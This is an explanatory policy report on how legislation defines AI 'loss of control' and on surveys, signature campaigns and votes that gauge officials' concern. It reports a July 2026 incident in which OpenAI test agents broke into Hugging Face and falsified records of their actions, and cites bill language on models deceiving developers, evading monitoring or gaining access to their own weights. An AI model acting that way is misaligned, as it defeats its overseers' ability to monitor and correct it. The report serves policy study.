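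The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is more specific. Its signatories must assess four systemic risks for every such model: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes. Of the legal texts, this comes closest to the definition Bengio's experts use. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission in another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine companies under these provisions since 2 August 2026.

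### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident to which the model contributes in one of three ways. The third, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, is "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing such risks, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

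The law defines reportable incidents separately. A developer must report a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" within 15 days. This clause would not cover a model that copied itself to a foreign server and ran there for a month without hurting anyone, though researchers would call that a loss of control. Another clause, on models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, might cover it.

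New York's legislators first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required companies to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the behaviour showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, though New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A frontier safety bill passed in Illinois in the spring of 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, published by Rep. Trahan's office, groups the Illinois law, SB 315, with California's and New York's as closely related.

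### The federal texts of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, came before all of these. It required companies to report models with certain abilities, including "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", which it listed alongside help with weapons of mass destruction and powerful cyberattacks. Because the clause covered what a model could do, a company would have had to report before anything went wrong.

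The framework that Mitt Romney and three other senators released in April 2024 did not include loss of control. It covered four "extreme risks" (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear), and a federal body would have licensed frontier models only after examining them for those risks. The senators probably left out loss of control because they were thinking of terrorists and hostile states. They also wanted a narrow proposal that both parties could accept. Their framework would incidentally have covered some of the relevant abilities, notably hacking. A bill later that year would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, but the U.S. Congress did not pass it.

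### Definitions in the bills before Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included loss of control in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior", meaning behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme that would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would also assess artificial superintelligence, which the senators define partly by its potential to modify itself to get around human control. Their 2023 framework had used "safety brakes" as a consumer protection term, so by this measure their position had changed considerably in two years.

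The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This definition describes misalignment, a much broader category than loss of control in the strict sense.

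The bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models and to report incidents within 15 days. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a shutdown. A company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying the order would cost up to $20 million a day. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass the bill before the new members arrive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

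The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user. But it drops California's requirement that a loss of control cause an injury before it must be reported. Its list of reportable incidents includes "Loss of control of such model", without defining the phrase. Developers would have to report such an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the largest would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work, including for models they use only internally. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use for up to 90 days at a time.

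The outside assessors would judge whether a company had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Every licensing system involves this trade-off somehow, and writing it down lets others challenge it. But an assessor would have to estimate the probability of losing control, which Bengio's experts could not agree on. An assessor who was optimistic about the benefits could approve a model that Geoffrey Hinton would consider reckless.

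As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations of the same kind, a provision Lieu opposes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not published new bill text, and Lieu was drafting his own testing and auditing bill. The change matters less for loss of control than for other subjects, since the federal reporting clause is already stricter than California's.

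The draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar is the least certain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft would give companies a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. Cruz has described the catastrophic risks as biological or nuclear threats. If the final text follows him, the Senate's main bill will leave out loss of control, as Romney's framework did.

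Federal drafters have also used similar words for things other than AI escaping human control. An amendment drafted for Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, in June 2026 covers "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure", such as the power grid (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The statute banning superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar propose would also need a careful definition of the term, now that Trump has made "super intelligence" the official term for all AI.

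| Text | Definition | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | People lose the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model | Putting a highly capable model on the EU market | Assess and reduce the risk; report serious incidents | European Commission | In force; the Code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Model evades control, with mass harm; loss of control that injures someone | Training above 10²⁶ operations; an incident | Publish and follow a safety plan; report within 15 days | State attorney general | In force |
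| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | As in California | Safety plan; report within 72 hours | State attorney general | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Biden's order | Ability to evade human control through deception | Training above a computing threshold | Report safety tests | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| Romney framework | None; four kinds of misuse | Developing a frontier model | Obtain a licence before release | A federal body | Never enacted |
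| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | "Loss-of-control scenario"; "scheming behavior" | Developing an advanced system | Take part in federal testing | Energy Department | Not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pursuit of an unintended goal | An incident outside testing | Keep shutdown ability; report within 15 days; obey orders | Homeland Security Department | In House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | "Loss of control", undefined | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; imminent catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours; accept outside assessment | Commerce Department, attorneys general | In House committee; Trahan is revising it |
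| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence | Building it | Do not build it; pause advanced AI | New federal agency | In Senate committee |
| Senate draft | "Catastrophic risks" | Developing the most capable models | Take reasonable precautions | Commerce Department | No text by mid-September |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that disagreements over definitions and scope may seem small but have often blocked legislation. The July breach shows that definitions and scope can matter a great deal.

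### Which laws would have covered the July breach?

California's law was in force when agents run by OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was killed or injured, so the clause on loss of control did not apply, but the clause on deception may have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer designed the test to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, but METR's investigators found that the agents also falsified records of their own actions, which OpenAI had not asked them to do. OpenAI could reply that the falsification was on a small scale and showed no greater risk of catastrophe.

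If the clause did apply, OpenAI owed the Office of Emergency Services a report within 15 days of discovering the incident. The law exempts such reports from public-records requests, so outsiders have no easy way to check whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary.

European law is harder to apply. The AI Act exempts testing done before a company puts a model on the market, and that exemption would cover the unreleased model that took part in the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* also names GPT-5.6 Sol, which the Act would cover only if OpenAI already offered it in Europe. In that case OpenAI, which has signed the Code, would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for failing to report it, because its power to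 do so began 17 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Rep. Lieu offered the AI Kill Switch Act as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", according to his office's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. But the bill would probably not have applied to the breach, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were taking a test. Tom's Hardware noticed this within days. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its sponsors, Lieu and Moran, evidently wrote the exclusion without the breach in mind. They introduced the bill ten days later without removing it.

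The exclusion has a good purpose. Companies deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to find it, and they would have a reason to test less if each success brought a federal report or a shutdown order. California's narrower exclusion protects that work without exempting everything else that goes wrong during a test. A government lawyer could also argue that the July test stopped counting as red-teaming when the agents reached the internet, since Lieu and Moran define red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment". But they leave "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI could argue that the term covers the whole episode.

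The bill has two other gaps. It covers only companies that offer their models to others, and one of the models in July was not yet ready to be offered. It also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt a new model during the year of its release, when its developer knows least about it. The homeland security secretary could close both gaps by regulation, because the bill lets the department update the definitions of covered companies and technology. The bill gives no such power over the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for tests.

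Even without that exclusion, lawyers would argue about whose goal the agents were pursuing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". If so, there was no unintended goal and no loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI called the behaviour misaligned, which supports the view that the goal was unintended, but the company subject to the order would also be the main source of evidence about its own intentions. Loss of control would be easier to prove if the law defined it by what the system did, such as entering computers without authorisation. Thierer also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. That criticism is fair for a detailed technical rule, but less so for a duty to keep a working off switch.

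The FRONTIER Act covers the breach better, perhaps because its sponsors finished it after OpenAI's announcement. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, said in the release from Rep. Trahan's office that incidents like this one "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The reporting duty has no general exemption for tests, sets no minimum harm, and covers models in internal use, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI's lawyers could have used the strict meaning and pointed out that staff had stopped the agents.

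The 72 hours run from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If they started when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the company would have met the deadline, since it went public within about a day. But if regulators counted the activity that one of its teams had noticed in late May as a loss of control, a report would have reached the Commerce Department more than a month before the attack.

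The other proposals would have helped less directly or restricted much more AI work. The power to block releases in the Senate draft would not stop a model from misbehaving before release, although a duty of care might have made OpenAI leave its monitoring on. Federal testers under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might have found the deception in advance, but they would have needed better containment than OpenAI had. The pause that Sanders and Casar want might have prevented the test, along with most other work on advanced AI.

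The reporting duties in these texts fall on developers and begin only when a developer knows of something to report. None would have applied to Irregular, the outside firm that ran Meta's and Google's tests. Anthropic found its incidents only when it searched its records in July, and outside assessors with access to those records might have found them sooner.

Employees might also warn of problems if they felt free to speak. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu cosponsors, has been in a House committee since May 2025. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the committee had not yet taken it up for amendment.

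## How can one measure what officials believe?

The definitions in a bill are some evidence of what the few people who drafted it believe. But most legislators never draft one, and many security officials cannot discuss the subject in public. To find out what they think, researchers have surveyed officials and scored their public statements, and campaigners have asked legislators to sign a text. Votes and budgets are further evidence. Only one of the surveys described here included a direct question to officials about losing control of AI.

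### Surveys of officials

The best-documented survey covers local officials, who have almost no say over frontier AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey conducted with CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls these officials. CivicPulse drew random samples of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents, and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The two rounds used the same questions but different respondents, so the researchers could measure a change in the group's views but not in any individual's.

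| Response | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The researchers also asked about 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050. Most respondents expected more surveillance (83 per cent), more misinformation (69 per cent) and less secure data (64 per cent). None of the 17 was a loss of control over AI or a catastrophe caused by it. The closest was a war between great powers, which 56 per cent thought AI would make more likely, though people would still be the ones to start it.

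Growing pessimism about the period to 2100 is therefore hard to interpret. An official who answered "negative" in 2023 may have been thinking of extinction, unemployment or faked videos. Hatz and colleagues asked respondents to explain that answer in their own words, but report only the ratings in their account of the question. They also asked some respondents, chosen at random, to think first about local children who might still be alive in 2100. This moved the average answer by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, which could easily be chance. Support for regulation is similarly ambiguous. Rules to make AI "safe, robust, and fair" had 72 per cent support, but an official worried only about fairness would have agreed with them. More than half of the respondents did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

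In May 2023, the month Rishi Sunak met the heads of the AI companies, YouGov polled 108 British MPs, about a sixth of the House of Commons. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 per cent were optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. YouGov asked about jobs, fairness, the pace of development and particular uses of AI, but Appraise does not list control among the topics. The technology news site DIGIT reported that 67 per cent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Even if the 108 had been a perfect random sample, the margin of error would have been about nine points either way.

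Pollsters have questioned congressional aides, who draft much of Congress's legislation. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57 per cent favoured a combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) called the survey a rare glimpse into the views of 12,000 people. In the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*, 11 per cent of respondents on Capitol Hill thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework, while 48 per cent expected it to pass the farm bill.

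These polls measure what aides want and expect from Congress. An aide who thinks AI could kill everyone and one who thinks it is just a better search engine might give the same answers. No published survey appears to have asked members of a national legislature whether AI could escape human control.

### What 111 security practitioners said

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked security officials about loss of control in a survey that ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. According to IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, the 111 respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council, and many others were still serving in government (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

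In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined how respondents weighed the danger of losing control of highly advanced AI against its benefits. The idea came from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead. More than half of the respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

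The result compares two numbers from the same person and does not show how large either is. That majority includes both an official who puts the risk at one in a thousand and would accept none, and one who puts it at 20 per cent and would accept exactly that. The comparison is still more informative than asking whether someone is "concerned", because respondents have to consider how much risk they would accept in exchange for the technology.

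The survey's main weakness is its sample. About 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, so it measures the views of specialists rather than those of the typical colonel or intelligence analyst. Reiner and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who wrote the foreword with him, say they designed the sample to avoid a strong bias in either direction. But people willing to answer seventy questions about AI probably worry more about it, or hope for more from it, than their colleagues do. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the project, although IST says supporters do not determine its conclusions.

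Some of the headline claims are also hard to interpret. Mariami Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Yet Reiner and Shanahan describe a community that cannot agree on what form a loss of control would take, or whether anyone would notice it before it mattered. Some respondents may have counted any system that works without supervision as outside human control. At the same event, another speaker reported that 70 per cent thought AI already increased the risk of biological weapons and 33 per cent thought it would do so within two or three years. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so the two groups must overlap.

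IST closed the survey the day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents, so the results reflect what AI-minded security officials thought before the incident that most changed the debate.

### Scoring what members of Congress have said

When officials will not answer surveys, researchers can read what they have said in public. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post of 16 January 2026, tried to do this for every member of Congress. It used Anthropic's model Claude to search the web for each member's statements on AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a danger to humanity, and how far competition with China shaped their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member did not connect AI with China and 100 meant that China was their only motive.

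The author concluded that roughly 20 members, about 4 per cent of Congress, took AGI seriously. They came from both parties, with no obvious pattern from left to right. On the question of danger to humanity, however, most of the highest scorers were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to see AI only as a contest with China.

The author acknowledged that summarising people's beliefs is subjective, that politicians keep changing their positions, that scores from a language model are noisy, and that an AI had written much of the code. The author compared the quotations with their sources and found very few errors, and thought the scores they spot-checked were reasonable.

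A bigger difficulty is that the scores measure how seriously members take AGI, not whether they fear it will escape control. At least five of the 20 or so members were worried only about losing a race to China. The quotation supporting the inclusion of Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican, calls AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, which does not show that he worries about losing control of it. Jill Tokuda's rating rests on very few statements, including her question about loss of control at the China committee in June 2025. A member can therefore score highly after speaking for five minutes at the right hearing, while a colleague who has thought about the problem for years without speaking about it will not appear at all.

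The models found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. The charts rightly omit them, because silence is not evidence of disbelief. But the 4 per cent therefore counts only those who have spoken, and is probably too low as an estimate of belief. The exercise also predates the events of 2026. The list does not include Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were working on a bill about catastrophic risks by September.

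Counts of concerned officials are much less useful without the total number of officials considered. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone, collects alarmed remarks by politicians and concludes that an increasing number recognise the threat. Some of the remarks are clear, but the selection would look much the same whether 20 or 200 politicians agreed with them.

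### Signatures at Westminster

Asking officials to sign a statement avoids some of these problems, because everyone responds to the same words. ControlAI has briefed British legislators since late 2024 and asked them to support a four-sentence statement. The first sentence is about the Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads who have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second is in praise of specialised AI, and the third is a warning that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The fourth is a call for Britain to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

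Someone can sign this statement without believing that AI might escape human control. The sentence on extinction is about what other people have said, so it is true whether or not they are right. A legislator worried that a hostile state would build superintelligence could sign the third sentence, and the fourth matches Labour's 2024 manifesto. A signature is therefore good evidence of support for regulation, but weaker evidence of belief in the danger that ControlAI stresses.

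California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, among the campaign's supporters. The campaign had more than 100 supporters in February 2026 and reached 125 on 5 May. The most detailed evaluation, co-written by lgonza (2026), counts more than 160 meetings run by about three full-time staff. The evaluation is not independent, because the evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. The evaluators disclose all this.

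The evaluators estimated that about 48.5 per cent of the people ControlAI briefed went on to sign, counting only those who had not supported the campaign before they met its staff. Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives 78 per cent, which is far too high because some legislators signed by email or before their meeting began. If all 160 meetings had been with people who did not already support the campaign, the evaluators' rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so would have come from legislators who signed without needing a briefing.

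The rate also does not show how many legislators would agree if they heard the argument, because people who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than people who ignore the email.

The evaluators say ControlAI has reached about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, but they seem to have divided the 125 signatories by the membership of the two Houses at Westminster alone. Thirty-two of the signatories sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had 279 seats before the elections of May 2026.

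| Legislature | Signatories | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster, both Houses | 93 | About 1,400 | 6.6% |
| Devolved legislatures | 32 | 279 | 11.5% |
| All | 125 | About 1,680 | 7.4% |

The evaluators also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. By their figures, ControlAI gained about 70 parliamentarians a year at Westminster, while Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in its first year. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after sixteen months, and the rest of its Westminster supporters were peers. The evaluators note that the People's Pledge began with a famous cause, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's support, whereas few people had heard of superintelligence. That is a fair defence of the campaign's efficiency,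 but speed of recruitment is weak evidence of how deeply the recruits believe.

They also found that ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Most of ControlAI's signatories are backbenchers, who do not write government policy.

### Votes, budgets and breaks with the party

Actions that require some sacrifice from an official should be harder to fake, but there are few such actions to examine on loss of control. None of the federal bills that mention the danger appears to have reached a floor vote, so members of Congress have not had to take a public position by voting on one.

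The Senate's 99-to-1 rejection of a ban on state AI laws in July 2025 came nearest to a vote on loss of control, but it is ambiguous evidence of what senators believe. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues explain in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that states which regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. A senator could oppose that because of local broadband, children's safety or states' rights. One politician quoted by If Anyone Builds It refused to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but objected in the same sentence to the destruction of federalism. Because nearly every senator voted the same way, the vote also cannot separate those who fear AI from those who don't.

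In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel took on a little more risk in March 2026 by proposing an amendment to his own government's cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, sponsored it. Sobel then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which Downing Street opposes. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drew up the bill, and bills from individual members very rarely become law. At most eleven of the roughly 46 MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement sponsored the amendment, so support appears to shrink as the commitment grows, though some of the others may have disliked only the wording or the timing.

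Hawley's support for mandatory federal testing is another example, since the Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements. But as far as anyone can tell, neither he nor Sobel has lost a position over AI, so dissent did them little harm.

Budgets reveal a government's priorities better than those of individual officials. Britain funds its AI Security Institute far better than the United States funds CAISI, but most of the institute's work would also be useful against hackers and terrorists, so its budget is an imprecise measure of concern about losing control of AI. The Alignment Project is small, but it is a better measure because it deals only with misalignment and control.

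### Why public words mislead in both directions

Public statements can make belief look stronger than it is. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax told the House of Lords that superintelligence was humanity's most pressing issue and thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, according to the official record (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). He may have believed everything he said, but counting speeches would partly measure the campaign's work, and ControlAI's supporters would appear in both the signatures and the speeches. Lord Fairfax also quoted a more independent source, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. McCallum had warned in his annual lecture of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The head of a security agency has little reason to repeat a campaigner's alarm, so his remark deserves more weight than most speeches.

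Elections also distort the evidence of what legislators believe. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes members of both parties floating proposals two months before the vote, after the summer's incidents. Some were persuaded of the danger, while others took up the subject because voters were suddenly hearing about it.

Officials also have reasons to sound calmer than they feel. Before the campaign began, MPs and their staff told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 legislators later did. The MPs and staff had evidently underestimated their colleagues' willingness to sign, and legislators who make this mistake may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Officials may also think that speaking is pointless. If only one in nine people on Capitol Hill expects Congress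 to pass an AI framework, a member who is privately frightened can reasonably work on other bills instead. Serving intelligence officers have even less freedom, because their public views are supposed to match the government's.

The setting may also matter. At the House roundtable of April 2026, members voiced their fears while others were debating surveillance powers and the war with Iran, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*. But reporters were present, so the discussion was not private.

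Before the summer of 2026, public statements probably understated officials' concern, because speaking up brought little reward. That autumn, with heavy media coverage and an election close, they were more likely to exaggerate it.

### Expecting disaster without making it a priority

People can believe that AI is dangerous without making it a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses the quarter of voters who expected extinction but ranked other issues higher. That leaves about 2 per cent who both expected extinction and made AI a priority. Roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction therefore put AI among their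 top two issues, hardly more than the 6 per cent of all voters who did so, and expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to what people wanted politicians to work on.

One explanation is that many respondents did not mean their answers the way they would mean a forecast about their mortgage. The results depend heavily on the question.

| Poll | Question | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
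| Rethink Priorities, Britain, published 2024 | Name the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years, without a list | 9% |
| YouGov, United States, August 2025 | Choose up to three likeliest causes of extinction from a list | 16% |
| The Argument, United States, May–June 2026 | Is extinction because of AI likely? | 27% |

In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), respondents gave AI as an answer about as often as natural disasters. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI came well behind nuclear war (55 per cent) and climate change (34 per cent). The dates and countries differ, so wording does not explain the whole gap. But prompting clearly makes people more likely to give AI as an answer. A legislator who hears that a quarter of voters expect extinction should know that far fewer would bring it up themselves.

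Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, reported that the British public wanted far stricter regulation than its government did. In that YouGov poll of 2,344 adults, summarised in Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 60 per cent would ban AI smarter than humans and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Yet only about one member of Parliament in fifteen had signed ControlAI's milder text by May 2026. That gap partly overstates the difference in opinion, because pollsters asked everyone in their sample while ControlAI had met only some members of Parliament. Agreeing with a pollster also has no consequences, whereas a legislator has to defend a signature.

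Like voters, officials may believe that AI could escape control but give other problems priority. A minister might spend the day on hospitals because they are failing now and voters will notice. Researchers therefore need to ask about belief and priority separately. Jain and his colleagues expect opinion to move quickly if a crisis makes the danger concrete, and they conducted their poll before the break-in at Hugging Face.

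### What a good study would look like

A better survey would briefly define misuse and loss of control, and ask for the probability of each over a fixed period. It would then ask what respondents would accept to reduce the risk, such as a six-month delay to American companies that China did not match. IST's comparison of estimated and acceptable risk is a good model if the researchers publish both numbers. They should also ask voters the same questions in the same words, and report how many officials refused to take part.

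Anonymity would make officials less embarrassed to give their views, and a list experiment would help further. Half the respondents see four unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, that AI will probably escape human control within twenty years. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 30 per cent of officials accept the fifth statement, and nobody has revealed their own answer.

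But the method needs many respondents. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, two groups of 1,000 would give a margin of error of roughly nine points. Splitting the 108 MPs in the 2023 survey into two groups would give a margin of about 38 points, which is too wide to be useful. National legislatures are too small for the technique, but the 12,000 congressional aides are a large enough group.

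For legislators, an experiment with briefings would be more practical. Researchers could brief a random half of those who agree to a meeting immediately and the rest two months later, and question both groups anonymously in between. Comparing their answers would show how much the warning itself changes minds, which ControlAI's conversion rate can't. It would still be worth coding every member's speeches and votes, with two people scoring each one independently and recording silence as unknown.

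Researchers should also survey the same people more than once. IST could do this most easily by repeating its questions to the 111 practitioners who answered just before they learned that hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company on their own initiative.

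## Why do officials who hear the same warnings disagree?

No published study has asked national officials why they accept or dismiss the danger of losing control of AI. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which covered 690 local officials and topics such as self-driving vehicles and surgery by machine. Explanations of the disagreement therefore have to rely on what officials say and do, and several explanations predict much the same behaviour.

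Officials disagree partly because they have not all heard the same warning. The blogger thezvi complained that Jack Clark of Anthropic "constantly pulled back from the brink" in his June 2025 testimony to the House China committee, even though the company knew better than its audience how serious the problem was. Fifteen months later, Clark's chief executive told the Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk "to humanity as a whole" (dpa-AFX, 2026). Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that Schumer's private forums also gave executives extraordinary access to senators.

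Different briefings cannot fully explain the disagreement, though. At the "Rogue AI" hearing of September 2026, senators heard the same witnesses and still disagreed about whether America could risk slowing down.

### Experts who disagree too

Officials may disagree because experts do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see how others responded. Anonymous remarks from the 272 experts cover cyberweapons and chemical attacks, a gradual erosion of human judgement, and groups of AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. A government that wants a reassuring expert can find one, as the United States did when it invited Yann LeCun to the Security Council in 2024. South Korea invited Yoshua Bengio the following year.

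For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI researchers and engineers and received 111 responses. Thirty-five per cent of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, only 15 per cent agreed, against 41 per cent of the rest. Opinions also came in clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that it could be switched off and that others had overstated the catastrophic risks. An opposing cluster expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

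The numbers are too small to show that sceptics, in government or in laboratories, simply have not read the research. About 23 per cent of respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, which is some 26 people if everyone answered, so the 15 per cent is about four of them. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way round. Several of the best-informed respondents were safety researchers from a fellowship programme that also funded the study.

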